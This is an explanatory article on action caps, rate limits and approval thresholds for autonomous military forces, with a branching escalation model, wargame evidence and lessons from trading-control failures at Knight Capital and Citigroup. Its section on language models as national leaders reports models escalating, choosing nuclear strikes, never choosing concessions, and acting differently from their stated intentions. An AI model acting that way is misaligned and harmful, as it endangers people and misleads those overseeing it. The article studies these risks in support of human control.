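# Rate limits and escalation thresholds on autonomous military action

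## What a cap on autonomous military action is

A cap on autonomous military action is a limit on how much force armed machines may use before a person has to approve more. For example, a squadron of forty armed drones patrolling its own side of a disputed border might have orders that let it find and strike up to five enemy vehicles an hour on its own. A sixth strike within the hour needs an officer's approval, and so does any strike across the border. The five-an-hour rule is an action cap, or rate limit, which is the maximum number of actions of a stated kind that autonomous forces may take within a time window without human approval. The border rule is an approval threshold, which is a kind or severity of action that always needs human approval, however few such actions the force has taken.

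Neither idea is unusual. Stock exchanges limit the rate at which trading programs can send them orders, and draft international wording on autonomous weapons mentions the "number of engagements". In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update its directive on autonomy in weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on the push to set up a command for autonomous forces.

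### Who decides to fire

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon system that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The current US policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), uses nearly the same words. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the policy now says "an operator" where the 2012 edition said "a human operator". The change is smaller than it looks because the new edition defines an operator as a person.

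These weapons differ from others in how little the user knows in advance. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the environment triggers the weapon. The person who switches it on does not choose the specific target, time or place. Without a limit, that person also does not choose how many times a force of such weapons will fire.

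Writers usually classify these systems by the human's place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until someone approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon goes ahead unless a supervisor vetoes the attack or switches the system off. With a human in neither position, the weapon runs by itself after launch. The Pentagon's categories roughly match these, according to Just Security. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon picks its own targets while someone watches.

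The practical difference between approval and veto appears when the officer doesn't respond. If she has stepped out, is busy, or has lost radio contact, a weapon that needs her approval doesn't fire, while one subject only to her veto does.

Boulanin and colleagues borrow a finer, four-step scale. Users may deliberate over a target before every use of force, choose from a list the system offers, approve a target the system has already picked, or only keep the power to cancel. The two middle steps count as human control only if the person actually considers the target. Otherwise, the weapon is in effect autonomous.

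US Department of Defense policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which vary with the weapon and the situation. It does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy. A cap would be more definite, because it would set the point at which general judgment about a mission is no longer enough and a person has to approve the next strike.

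The same aircraft can operate at different levels of autonomy on different days. Anduril, an American defense company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and they can reportedly run a whole mission alone. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to engage, which puts the human in the loop. Just Security cites this as evidence that policy determines the level of autonomy as much as engineering does. An action cap makes that level depend on how many actions the system has recently taken. The border squadron, for example, operates autonomously for its first five strikes in an hour and with a human in the loop from the sixth on.

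### Escalation

Commanders would hope to use a cap to control escalation. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan et al., 2008), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of conflict that crosses a line at least one party considers significant. More shooting is therefore not escalation until somebody sees it as a change in kind. In 1995, NATO planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defense target in western Bosnia because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles in the conflict as a major step up.

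Vertical escalation raises the intensity of a conflict, for instance through new types of weapon or target. RAND also counts more frequent attacks and larger numbers of targets. Horizontal escalation widens the area of the conflict, for instance by striking across a boundary or violating a neutral state's territory. RAND adds a political dimension, which covers expanded war aims and looser rules of engagement (the orders that state when, where, against whom and how forces may use force). Events often fall under more than one heading. Bombing that moves closer to an enemy capital, for example, raises the intensity of the war and also changes where it is fought.

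The squadron's orders cover both military dimensions. The limit of five an hour restrains frequency and numbers, and the border rule applies to a location. An approval threshold on its own would miss escalation that builds up from ordinary actions. In the Second World War, the American submarine campaign against Japanese shipping went from being nearly insignificant to ruining Japan's economy, though no single sinking changed the terms of the war. A running count would at least have shown the growth.

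*Dangerous Thresholds* also separates three ways in which escalation comes about, and a cap has a different bearing on each.

Deliberate escalation happens when a state crosses a line more or less knowingly, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. A cap can do very little to prevent this, since the leaders who want the escalation can also approve it.

Inadvertent escalation happens when someone deliberately takes an action without realizing that it crosses the other side's threshold for escalation. The Tomahawks are one example, and a much more serious one is the United Nations advance into North Korea in 1950, which brought China into the war. Human approval helps only if the approver can see what the planner missed. The officer who thought Tomahawks were the sensible choice would presumably have approved their use.

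Accidental escalation starts with an event commanders didn't intend, such as a navigation error or a misidentified target. On August 24, 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities. A cap limits how many times an error can be repeated. If a squadron's software starts mistaking farm trucks for armor, the squadron can make at most a few wrong strikes before a person has to review them. But the mistaken bombing of London was a single raid, so even a low cap can allow a mistake that causes escalation.

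### The parts of a limit

The order "no more than five strikes an hour" is incomplete. Someone programming it needs six details specified, and omitting any of them allows some action the cap was meant to prevent.

| Part | In the squadron's orders | What slips through if the order leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Action class | Strikes on enemy vehicles | Strikes on boats or radar sites, jamming |
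| Number | Five | One "strike" that drops twelve bombs |
| Time window | One hour | Five strikes a minute |
| Forces covered | All forty drones together | Five strikes per drone, or 200 an hour |
| Approver | The squadron's duty officer | Approval by another program |
| Default if no answer comes | Hold fire | A strike that goes ahead because a radio failed |

The action class is the set of actions that the cap or threshold covers. Defining it by kind ("across this border") is easier than defining it by severity, because there is no agreed ranking of severity. The RAND paper leaves open whether the first conventional bombing of a city would look worse than the first gas attack on a military target.

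A cap needs a rule for how much of it each action uses up. The rule could count targets, munitions or missions, and these give very different limits. It must also specify whether a strike that a human approved counts toward the cap.

A cap that relies on approvals needs to define what each approval covers. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear under the Pentagon's definitions whether the drones may now hunt them one by one. The obvious remedy is to specify the targets and expiry time in each approval.

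Because enemies jam radios, the default for an unanswered request matters most when it is least convenient to follow. There is precedent for a strict default. An earlier edition of the directive, which the Department of Defense replaced in 2023, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not select and engage targets that no authorized operator had selected. Boulanin and colleagues describe similar fail-safe rules, under which a weapon stops, destroys itself or returns to a set area once it leaves its permitted bounds. An order could instead let the strike proceed after, say, two minutes without a reply, but that would turn the approval into a veto, and the squadron could again strike without anyone's approval.

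Existing weapons operate under several of these restrictions. Their users set the types of target, the area and the length of operation, and Boulanin and colleagues say users should also know the type and number of munitions an attack can deliver. A cap adds a count that is shared across many weapons and continues from one attack to the next.

### Circuit breakers and tripwires

People use the language of limits for two other devices that behave quite differently from a cap.

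A circuit breaker halts a whole category of activity when conditions become dangerous. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, proposes one for the battlefield. Treaties would require every military AI system to carry the breaker, which would rely on an "escalation metric" combining measures such as growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too fast, autonomous weapons and AI systems that advise commanders would pause or scale back offensive action on all sides. Surveillance would keep running so that commanders could see what was happening.

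A cap requires far less than a breaker does. The squadron only has to count its own strikes, with no information about the enemy's, and after the fifth its drones can keep flying, watching and requesting permission. One state can adopt a cap alone. A breaker needs a measurement that covers the entire conflict and an authority that everyone obeys, and Brown, Gould and Hamilton concede that combat has no equivalent of the stock exchange that halts trading. They also worry that an aggressor could reach its objectives without triggering the breaker, and they accept that defenders might suffer short-term tactical defeats. But a breaker responds to what people fear, a conflict that is speeding up, whereas the squadron could have used only three of its five strikes in the middle of a general war.

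A tripwire, in the sense of an automatic response, launches force when a condition is met, whereas a cap restrains it. The landmine is the plainest example of a tripwire, and Boulanin and colleagues call it arguably one of the oldest and crudest autonomous weapons. A cap and a tripwire may use the same sensor and the same line on the map, but at that line an approval threshold makes the machine stop and request approval, while a tripwire makes it fire. The term "automatic escalation thresholds" can refer to either, so it is important to check which one a force has.

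### Three ways to count

Programmers can implement a limit of "five an hour" in at least three ways, and in the worst case the number of actions these allow in an hour differs by a factor of two.

A fixed window resets the count at set clock times. With *N* = 5, the squadron can make five strikes between 12:00 and 13:00 and another five in the next hour. If it makes none before 12:59, it can make five then and five more at 13:00, so it can make ten strikes, or 2*N*, in about a minute without exceeding the cap.

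Suppose a sliding window allows five strikes per hour. Before each strike, the software counts those in the preceding hour and blocks the new strike if there have already been five. No sixty-minute period can therefore contain more than five strikes, though all five may come in the same second.

A token bucket holds at most *b* tokens and refills at a rate *r*. Each strike uses one token, and when the bucket is empty, the squadron has to ask permission to strike. In any interval of length *t*, the squadron starts with at most *b* tokens and gains at most *rt* more, so it can make at most *b* + *rt* strikes without asking.

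Suppose a programmer implements "five an hour" as a bucket of five tokens that gains five tokens an hour, or one every twelve minutes. The squadron makes five strikes at 12:59 and then one each at 13:11, 13:23, 13:35, 13:47 and 13:59. That makes ten in an hour, which matches the formula: 5 + 5 × 1 = 10. To keep every hour to at most five strikes, the bucket size *b* and one hour's refill can total at most five, for example a bucket of two with a refill of three an hour.

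| Rule | Most strikes in any two minutes | In any hour | In any 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 5 per clock hour | 10 | 10 | 125 |
| Sliding window, 5 per hour | 5 | 5 | 120 |
| Token bucket, *b* = 5, *r* = 5 per hour | 5 | 10 | 125 |
| Token bucket, *b* = 2, *r* = 3 per hour | 2 | 5 | 74 |

The fixed window is hard to defend for this purpose because it permits its largest burst at a predictable time. The choice between the bucket and the sliding window depends on what the other side is likely to notice. Five vehicles destroyed in a second may look like the start of an offensive, while the same five destroyed over an hour may look like a border skirmish. The bucket lets a commander set the burst size and the steady rate separately. The sliding window has only one limit to set, but it is simple enough for a tired officer to check in her head.

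### Three tests

Getting the arithmetic right is the easy part. Whether a limit of this kind is any use depends on three further questions.

A cap has to be specifiable, enforceable and compatible with defense. To specify it, the drones have to tell an enemy vehicle from a farm truck and one side of the border from the other, and the class of actions it limits has to bear some relation to the lines the adversary cares about. To enforce it, forty drones that have lost contact with each other still have to share one count of five, and a commander in a hurry should not be able to change the five to fifty without anyone noticing. Even a cap that meets both requirements perfectly can lead to the loss of the border, because if sixty enemy vehicles cross at once, the squadron may stop five and then needs permission to stop the other fifty-five.

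## How a cap could slow an escalation, and the evidence that one is needed

A commander would accept those difficulties only if uncapped machines were dangerous enough to justify them. The argument that they are depends on two claims. The first is that opposing autonomous forces react to each other faster than their commanders can follow, and the second is that each reaction can provoke a larger one. If both are true, a small incident can become a large battle before anyone has decided to fight it. A cap would limit the damage done before a person decides whether to fight.

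According to CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, Chinese scholars speak of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar". Both terms mean combat that moves too fast for humans to control. CNAS warned that people who hand control to machines to keep up might lose the ability to manage escalation and find it harder to end a war.

The claim that replies will grow rests partly on incentives. Brown, Gould and Hamilton, in their article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, compare combat to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game played once in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. For a system built to maximize its chance of winning, hitting back harder may always be the best next move, even when both sides would do better to stop.

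### A simple model

Suppose a Red drone fires one mistaken shot across the border, and every attack by either side then draws an average of 1.5 replies from the other side two minutes later. These numbers are illustrative. On average, Blue makes 1.5 attacks in the first round of replies, Red makes 2.25 in the second, and round *n* has 1.5ⁿ. The fifteenth round, half an hour after the first shot, has about 438 attacks, bringing the total for both sides to about 1,312.

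The exchange grows only because each attack draws more than one reply on average. At 0.8 replies per attack, it would die out on its own after an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 attacks, and a cap would make little difference. Above one reply per attack, the damage depends on how many rounds take place before somebody intervenes. If a commander needs twenty minutes to understand the situation and order a halt, replies every two minutes allow ten rounds and about 171 attacks. With replies every ten minutes, the commander could stop the exchange after about five attacks.

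If Blue has the border squadron's cap of five attacks an hour, it uses nearly all of them in its first two rounds of replies. Ten minutes after the first shot, when Blue would otherwise make seven or eight more attacks, its software needs permission. Red then has almost nothing to reply to, and the exchange ends at about 14 attacks. This assumes that Red fires only in reply. If Red's machines are carrying out an offensive and escalate on the same schedule whatever Blue does, the cap limits Blue's attacks but not Red's.

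| Attacks in the first half hour | Red only replies | Red escalates whatever Blue does |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1,312 | 1,312 |
| Blue capped at five | 14 | 530, of which Red makes 525 |
| Both capped at five | 10 | 10 |

If both sides have a cap, the total is ten whether the true reply rate is 3 or 30, so neither side needs to know the rate to benefit. A cap on only one side helps a lot to contain an accident but would do very little against an invasion.

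The model treats all attacks as equal, but they differ in severity, so a force would also need approval thresholds for the most serious ones. The model also covers only half an hour. If nobody uses the pause to settle the matter, the counts reset and the machines can start again, so two forces each capped at five attacks an hour could still make a total of 240 in a day.

### Wargames with human players

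The most direct test of the claim about speed is a wargame that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players had AI and autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The researchers reported that the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation, but they called the work exploratory and asked for games with other scenarios. The designers of any wargame decide how fast its machines react, so the result can suggest how people might fare against machines of that speed but not whether real machines would be that fast.

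Players in the game also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. A cap is one such setting, so if Blue raised its limit from five to fifty during a crisis and Red found out, Red could take it as a threat before any drone had fired. RAND also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly those meant to de-escalate. Machines that missed these signals would keep replying at a high rate while one side was trying to stop, which is a good reason to bring in a person early.

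Other wargames suggest that drones calm a crisis. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) had national security professionals respond to the shootdown of an American military aircraft. He randomly told some that it was a drone and others that it had a crew, and kept the rest of the scenario the same. The results supported what he calls remote-controlled restraint, the idea that losing a drone creates less pressure to retaliate. For the 2022 journal version, he checked the findings with a survey experiment. In a talk called *Game of Drones*, he set out his broader theory that drones make clashes between states more frequent but less intense.

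In the branching model, that means more first shots and a lower reply rate, which could be a very good trade. Ten separate incidents at 0.8 replies per attack produce about fifty attacks in all, while a single incident at 1.5 produces 1,312 in half an hour. But Lin-Greenberg measured the restraint of people who had time to think about a shootdown. An autonomous system that replies by itself takes those people out of the exchange, and it will treat a lost drone as minor only if somebody has programmed it to. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) also raised the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react as his participants did.

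Real incidents support both sides. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the lack of a crew with keeping the shootdown from starting a wider war. An article in The Forge, an Australian defense publication, argues that the same event shows a moral hazard, because Iranian commanders took the shot expecting few consequences for downing a drone. These readings are compatible, since a drone may be more tempting to shoot down and its loss easier to forgive. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and the United States launched cyberattacks on Iranian radar sites and missile batteries instead. The cancelled strike is a fair example of how a short delay can help limit escalation.

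The Forge describes a stronger case from February 10, 2018. An armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israel shot it down and then struck the airbase that launched it. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid. Israel answered with strikes on Syrian air defenses and on military positions near Damascus, and the exchange continued until Russia intervened. In this case, each reply was larger than the one before. But it doesn't support an action cap well, because the exchange began with one drone and Israel's leaders chose to retaliate, so a limit of five autonomous attacks an hour would never have applied. A rule that drones need approval to cross a border might have prevented the first step, but only if Iran's commanders hadn't wanted the flight.

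### Language models as national leaders

Many recent experiments replace the human players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These experiments provide better evidence on whether each side responds with increasing force than on speed, because the models take turns and don't need to act before a human does.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one model each run an imaginary country for fourteen turns, each representing a day. The countries chose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. Another model summarized the consequences, and every country received the summary before the next turn. The researchers tested five models on three opening scenarios (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

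The researchers sorted the actions into six grades of severity and gave grade *x* a score of 2ˣ − 4. De-escalation scores −2, a status-quo action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. They added up each country's scores for the day and averaged the totals across the eight countries. The scale works for comparing models, but it would be a poor way to count actions against a cap, because a nuclear strike would count for little more than two conventional attacks, and thirty peace overtures would cancel it out.

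All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the fourteen days. GPT-3.5's escalation score rose the most, from 10.15 to 26.02 in the neutral scenario. Nuclear actions were rare among the safety-trained models. In the neutral scenario, they made up about 0.2 percent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none. GPT-4-Base, which lacked safety training, chose them about 7 percent of the time. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern behind the jumps. A supervisor who waits for a worrying trend might get no warning of such a jump, but a cap applies whether or not anyone notices a trend.

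In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had a later generation of models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the stated intention. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and notified only the side whose action it had changed.

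One or both sides used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. After nuclear threats and strikes, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. The models' options included eight concessions, but no model ever chose one. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice. In his main account, Payne attributes both cases to accidents that escalated a choice that was already extreme, but in some footnotes he describes the final step as the model's own.

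His finding about deadlines is more useful for designing limits. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically went no higher than nuclear posturing. When it faced defeat by a fixed turn, it typically went beyond threatening a strategic nuclear attack. An army that tests its planning software in calm conditions could easily miss this. A cap outside the planner would apply with or without a deadline.

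Other experiments make such results look less general. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral-7B. Its average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering its randomness setting cut the score to 3.33, and an instruction to think about de-escalation before acting cut it to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear actions. They concluded that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature. But countries still escalated somewhat under every treatment. Such an instruction may lower the reply rate, but unlike a cap, it doesn't limit the total.

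In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected escalation but at first found very little. Their AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and they avoided war even after one state, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson made only a few runs of each version, and their players could write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. Still, military planning software would normally have an objective, so the version in which the players used nuclear weapons resembles it most.

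The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time on only 43 percent of questions. On 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

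Part of the gap between 2 percent and Payne's 95 percent arises because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of whole games. His games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 choices between the two players. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the live opponent and the rules of the game. The same arithmetic also favors caps, because a rare bad choice becomes likely when machines choose often, and a cap limits how often they choose alone.

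These experiments can show that a model's advice changes with its goals, its deadline or simple repetition, which matters to any staff that uses one to draft plans. They can't show how quickly a drone squadron would return fire, because that depends on sensors, ammunition and orders, none of which a model playing a president has. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and note that actions in it take effect without delay. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their figures don't show that the models are more dangerous than the officers they would advise.

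### Is a flash war plausible?

A flash war is a conflict that machines escalate before people can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs helped drive American share prices down within minutes. Brown, Gould and Hamilton argue that if this could happen in a tightly regulated market, it could happen even faster on a battlefield.

But weapons take time to reach their targets. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometers an hour needs about 13 minutes to cover 200 kilometers. A small drone at 150 kilometers an hour needs 80 minutes, and a warship at 30 knots needs more than three and a half hours. If each side must wait for the previous attack to arrive before replying, a commander who needs 20 minutes to react can stop most long-range exchanges after a round or two.

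But a reply doesn't always have to wait. Software can respond to a launch as soon as a radar detects it, so two sides could fire most of their missiles before the first one lands. Jamming and cyberattacks cross any distance almost instantly. Some forces are also very close together. The 150-kilometer-an-hour drone covers five kilometers in two minutes, so the model's two-minute rounds are realistic for drones already circling near each other's troops, but much too short for fleets hundreds of kilometers apart, unless those fleets fire on warning.

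Nobody has observed a flash war. Brown, Gould and Hamilton argue from the market crash and from hypothetical attacks on Taiwan and on the Suwalki Gap, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash wars among the new risks that writers expect from military AI. The lack of cases is some evidence that the risk is low, but its strength depends on how many chances there have been for a flash war to start. If thirty encounters between forces that could both fire without approval had ended without a spiral, the chance of one at each encounter could still be nearly one in ten, at the 95 percent confidence level. The real number of such encounters is hard to know and probably small. Payne makes a similar point about the norm against using nuclear weapons, which may look stronger than it is because no crisis has yet tested it hard enough.

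So a flash war is plausible between drone forces at close quarters or between missile forces that fire on warning, but it is rather speculative elsewhere. A navy therefore needs a rate limit less urgently than the border squadron does.

### Red lines in software

Some critics worry that putting red lines into software would itself cause escalation. In a 2020 article, James Johnson examines the risks of "automating escalation", or giving machines authority in advance to use force. He argues that tools that replace human empathy and intuition in strategic decisions will be fundamentally destabilizing.

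Such rules could set each other off. If the two sides in the 2018 exchange had programmed their responses, the Iranian drone crossing the line could have led Israeli software to launch a strike on the base it came from. Syrian software could then have fired at the attacking aircraft, and the loss of an F-16 could have triggered automated Israeli strikes on air defenses and positions near Damascus. Each rule might have seemed proportionate to the officer who wrote it, but together they could have turned one drone flight into an attack near a capital, with little time for Russia or anyone else to step in.

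Every rule in that chain is a tripwire, but a cap or an approval threshold only withholds fire, which gives the other side's rules nothing to react to. In the branching model, each attack that Blue withholds also removes the 1.5 replies it would have drawn, and all the replies to those. This works even if only Blue has a cap and Red's forces run entirely on tripwires, because Blue trips them less often.

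The defense fails if Red's software has orders to advance wherever resistance weakens, because Blue's pause in firing will then bring on an attack. It also fails if reaching the cap automatically triggers more launches by Blue. Suppose the squadron's orders treat a full cap as proof of a general attack and release the other drones. A fifth strike, on a farm truck that the software mistakes for armor, could then fill the cap and start the offensive. A full cap should therefore trigger only a request for approval.

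## Order limits in financial markets as a model

Securities firms already use software that stops a machine after a set number of actions until a person restarts it. The United States adopted rules on automated orders in 2010, and the EU followed in 2016. Regulators have published detailed accounts of what happened when firms' limits failed, so finance is the best-documented test of how such limits work in daily use.

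### How an order reaches the market

Suppose a trading program generates an order to buy 10,000 shares at $50 each, for a total of $500,000. The order must pass several checks before it leaves the firm. Firms arrange these checks differently, and the limits here are illustrative.

1. The price collar compares the order with the market price. With a collar of 5 percent and a market price of $49, it blocks any bid above $51.45, so this one passes.
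2. The size limit blocks orders above, say, 20,000 shares or $1 million. The order passes again.
3. The capital threshold adds the order to everything the firm already holds or has on order. If the firm may not exceed $10 million and is already at $9.7 million, this order would take it to $10.2 million, so the software rejects it.
4. The message limit counts how many orders, changes and cancellations the program has sent in the last second, and blocks any excess.

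A kill switch is the last resort. It cancels the firm's open orders and stops it from sending more, whatever their price or size.

The price collar and the size limit work like approval thresholds, because they apply to each order separately. The capital threshold and the message limit work like action caps, because whether an order passes depends on what the program has already done. A firm could build its message limit as a token bucket.

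### What the rules require

In the United States, brokers' orders are subject to Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that give their customers access. The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires controls that reject orders exceeding preset credit or capital thresholds, as well as likely mistakes, such as duplicates and orders with an abnormal price or size. The rule doesn't set numerical limits, so each broker chooses its own. Brokers must review their controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify them.

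The rule requires the checks to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund that trades through the broker can't loosen the limits on its own orders. The broker may assign certain legal checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it must keep control of the financial limits. For the border squadron, the equivalent would be a strike count that the squadron can't edit. But the rule only prevents customers from controlling the limits, so a broker that trades with its own money still sets its own.

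The EU's rules, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), regulate firms' internal operations more closely. Article 15 requires price collars, size limits and message limits, and firms must count every order toward these limits as soon as they send it. It also requires "repeated automated execution throttles", which count how many times a trading strategy has run. After a number of runs that the firm sets in advance, the trading system shuts off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

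This throttle is the closest existing rule to a military action cap, and it is stricter in one way because Article 15 gives it no time window. An hourly cap resets by itself, but a squadron with a throttle set at five would make five strikes and then wait for a person, even if the wait lasted a week. However, somebody would have to answer a request after every five strikes, even when the fighting was slow and routine. The protection also depends on the number the firm chooses, since a limit of a million runs would protect almost nobody.

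Turning the system back on after it reaches its limit gives it a full new allowance. Article 15 has a separate procedure for sending a single order that a firm's controls have blocked. The exception must be temporary, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management staff must verify it, and a designated individual must authorize it. A military cap also needs to distinguish between approving one more strike and resetting the count. If the cap is five, an officer can consider the target of a sixth strike before approving it, but resetting the count allows five more strikes at targets she hasn't seen.

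Exchanges run their own checks. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires them to limit how many orders each member sends per second. They also apply price collars and size limits, according to the text of Article 20 in Better Regulation's *Pre-trade and post-trade controls*. So if a firm's broken software lets an order through, the exchange still checks that order on computers the firm doesn't run.

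### Knight Capital's disconnected limit

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of its order router for about 45 minutes. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an old function called Power Peg, which had a counter that stopped it once a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

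A technician installing new code on the router's eight servers in July 2012 missed one, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, so incoming orders with that flag reactivated the old function on the missed server. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

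Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account that collected these unexplained trades, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight relied on people to watch a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where it came from.

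Knight also had a 9.5 percent price collar, but it didn't cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders.

Warnings didn't help much either. Starting at 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once the trouble started, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which activated Power Peg there too. Brown, Gould and Hamilton, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, note a similar effect in the 2010 flash crash, when investors who stepped in sold their holdings and deepened the fall. People who intervene in a fast failure need to stop the machine before they try to repair it, and Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect.

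Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

A drone squadron could fail in the same way if a screen at headquarters showed 240 strikes when the limit was five, while the drones kept firing. A count limits strikes only if the software that releases each weapon has to check it first.

### Citigroup's hard blocks and soft alerts

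A hard block stops an action, and the person at the keyboard can't override it, whereas a soft alert is a warning they can dismiss. Citigroup's London trading firm used both on May 2, 2022. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, each described the results in a *Final Notice* (2024).

A trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created an order for 58 million units of a share index, worth $444 billion. The trader checked the field for the order's value, which should have shown the quantity multiplied by the index price of about $7,684. The price feed was down, so the software multiplied by minus one instead and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and went ahead.

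At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks and the rest were soft alerts, which the trader dismissed all at once without scrolling down. Another window then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
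| The trading system refused them on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Whole basket (values rounded) | 349 | $444 billion |

The trading program was spreading the sales over the rest of the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the order at 9:10. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

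The hard blocks at entry worked as Citigroup had configured them, but they applied only to individual stocks. The limit was $2 billion per stock, so a basket of 349 stocks could reach $698 billion without exceeding it. Capping each drone but not the squadron leaves the same gap. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on whole baskets since 2013, and the FCA concluded that such a block in London would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup added one eleven days after the incident, set at $4 billion, and cut the limit per stock to $250 million. The lower limit per stock would still have allowed a basket of about $87 billion, so the limit on the whole basket matters more.

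London had a soft alert for baskets above $100 million. The price feed was down, so the alert couldn't calculate the basket's value. Its message appeared at the bottom of the list and showed only that the value was missing.

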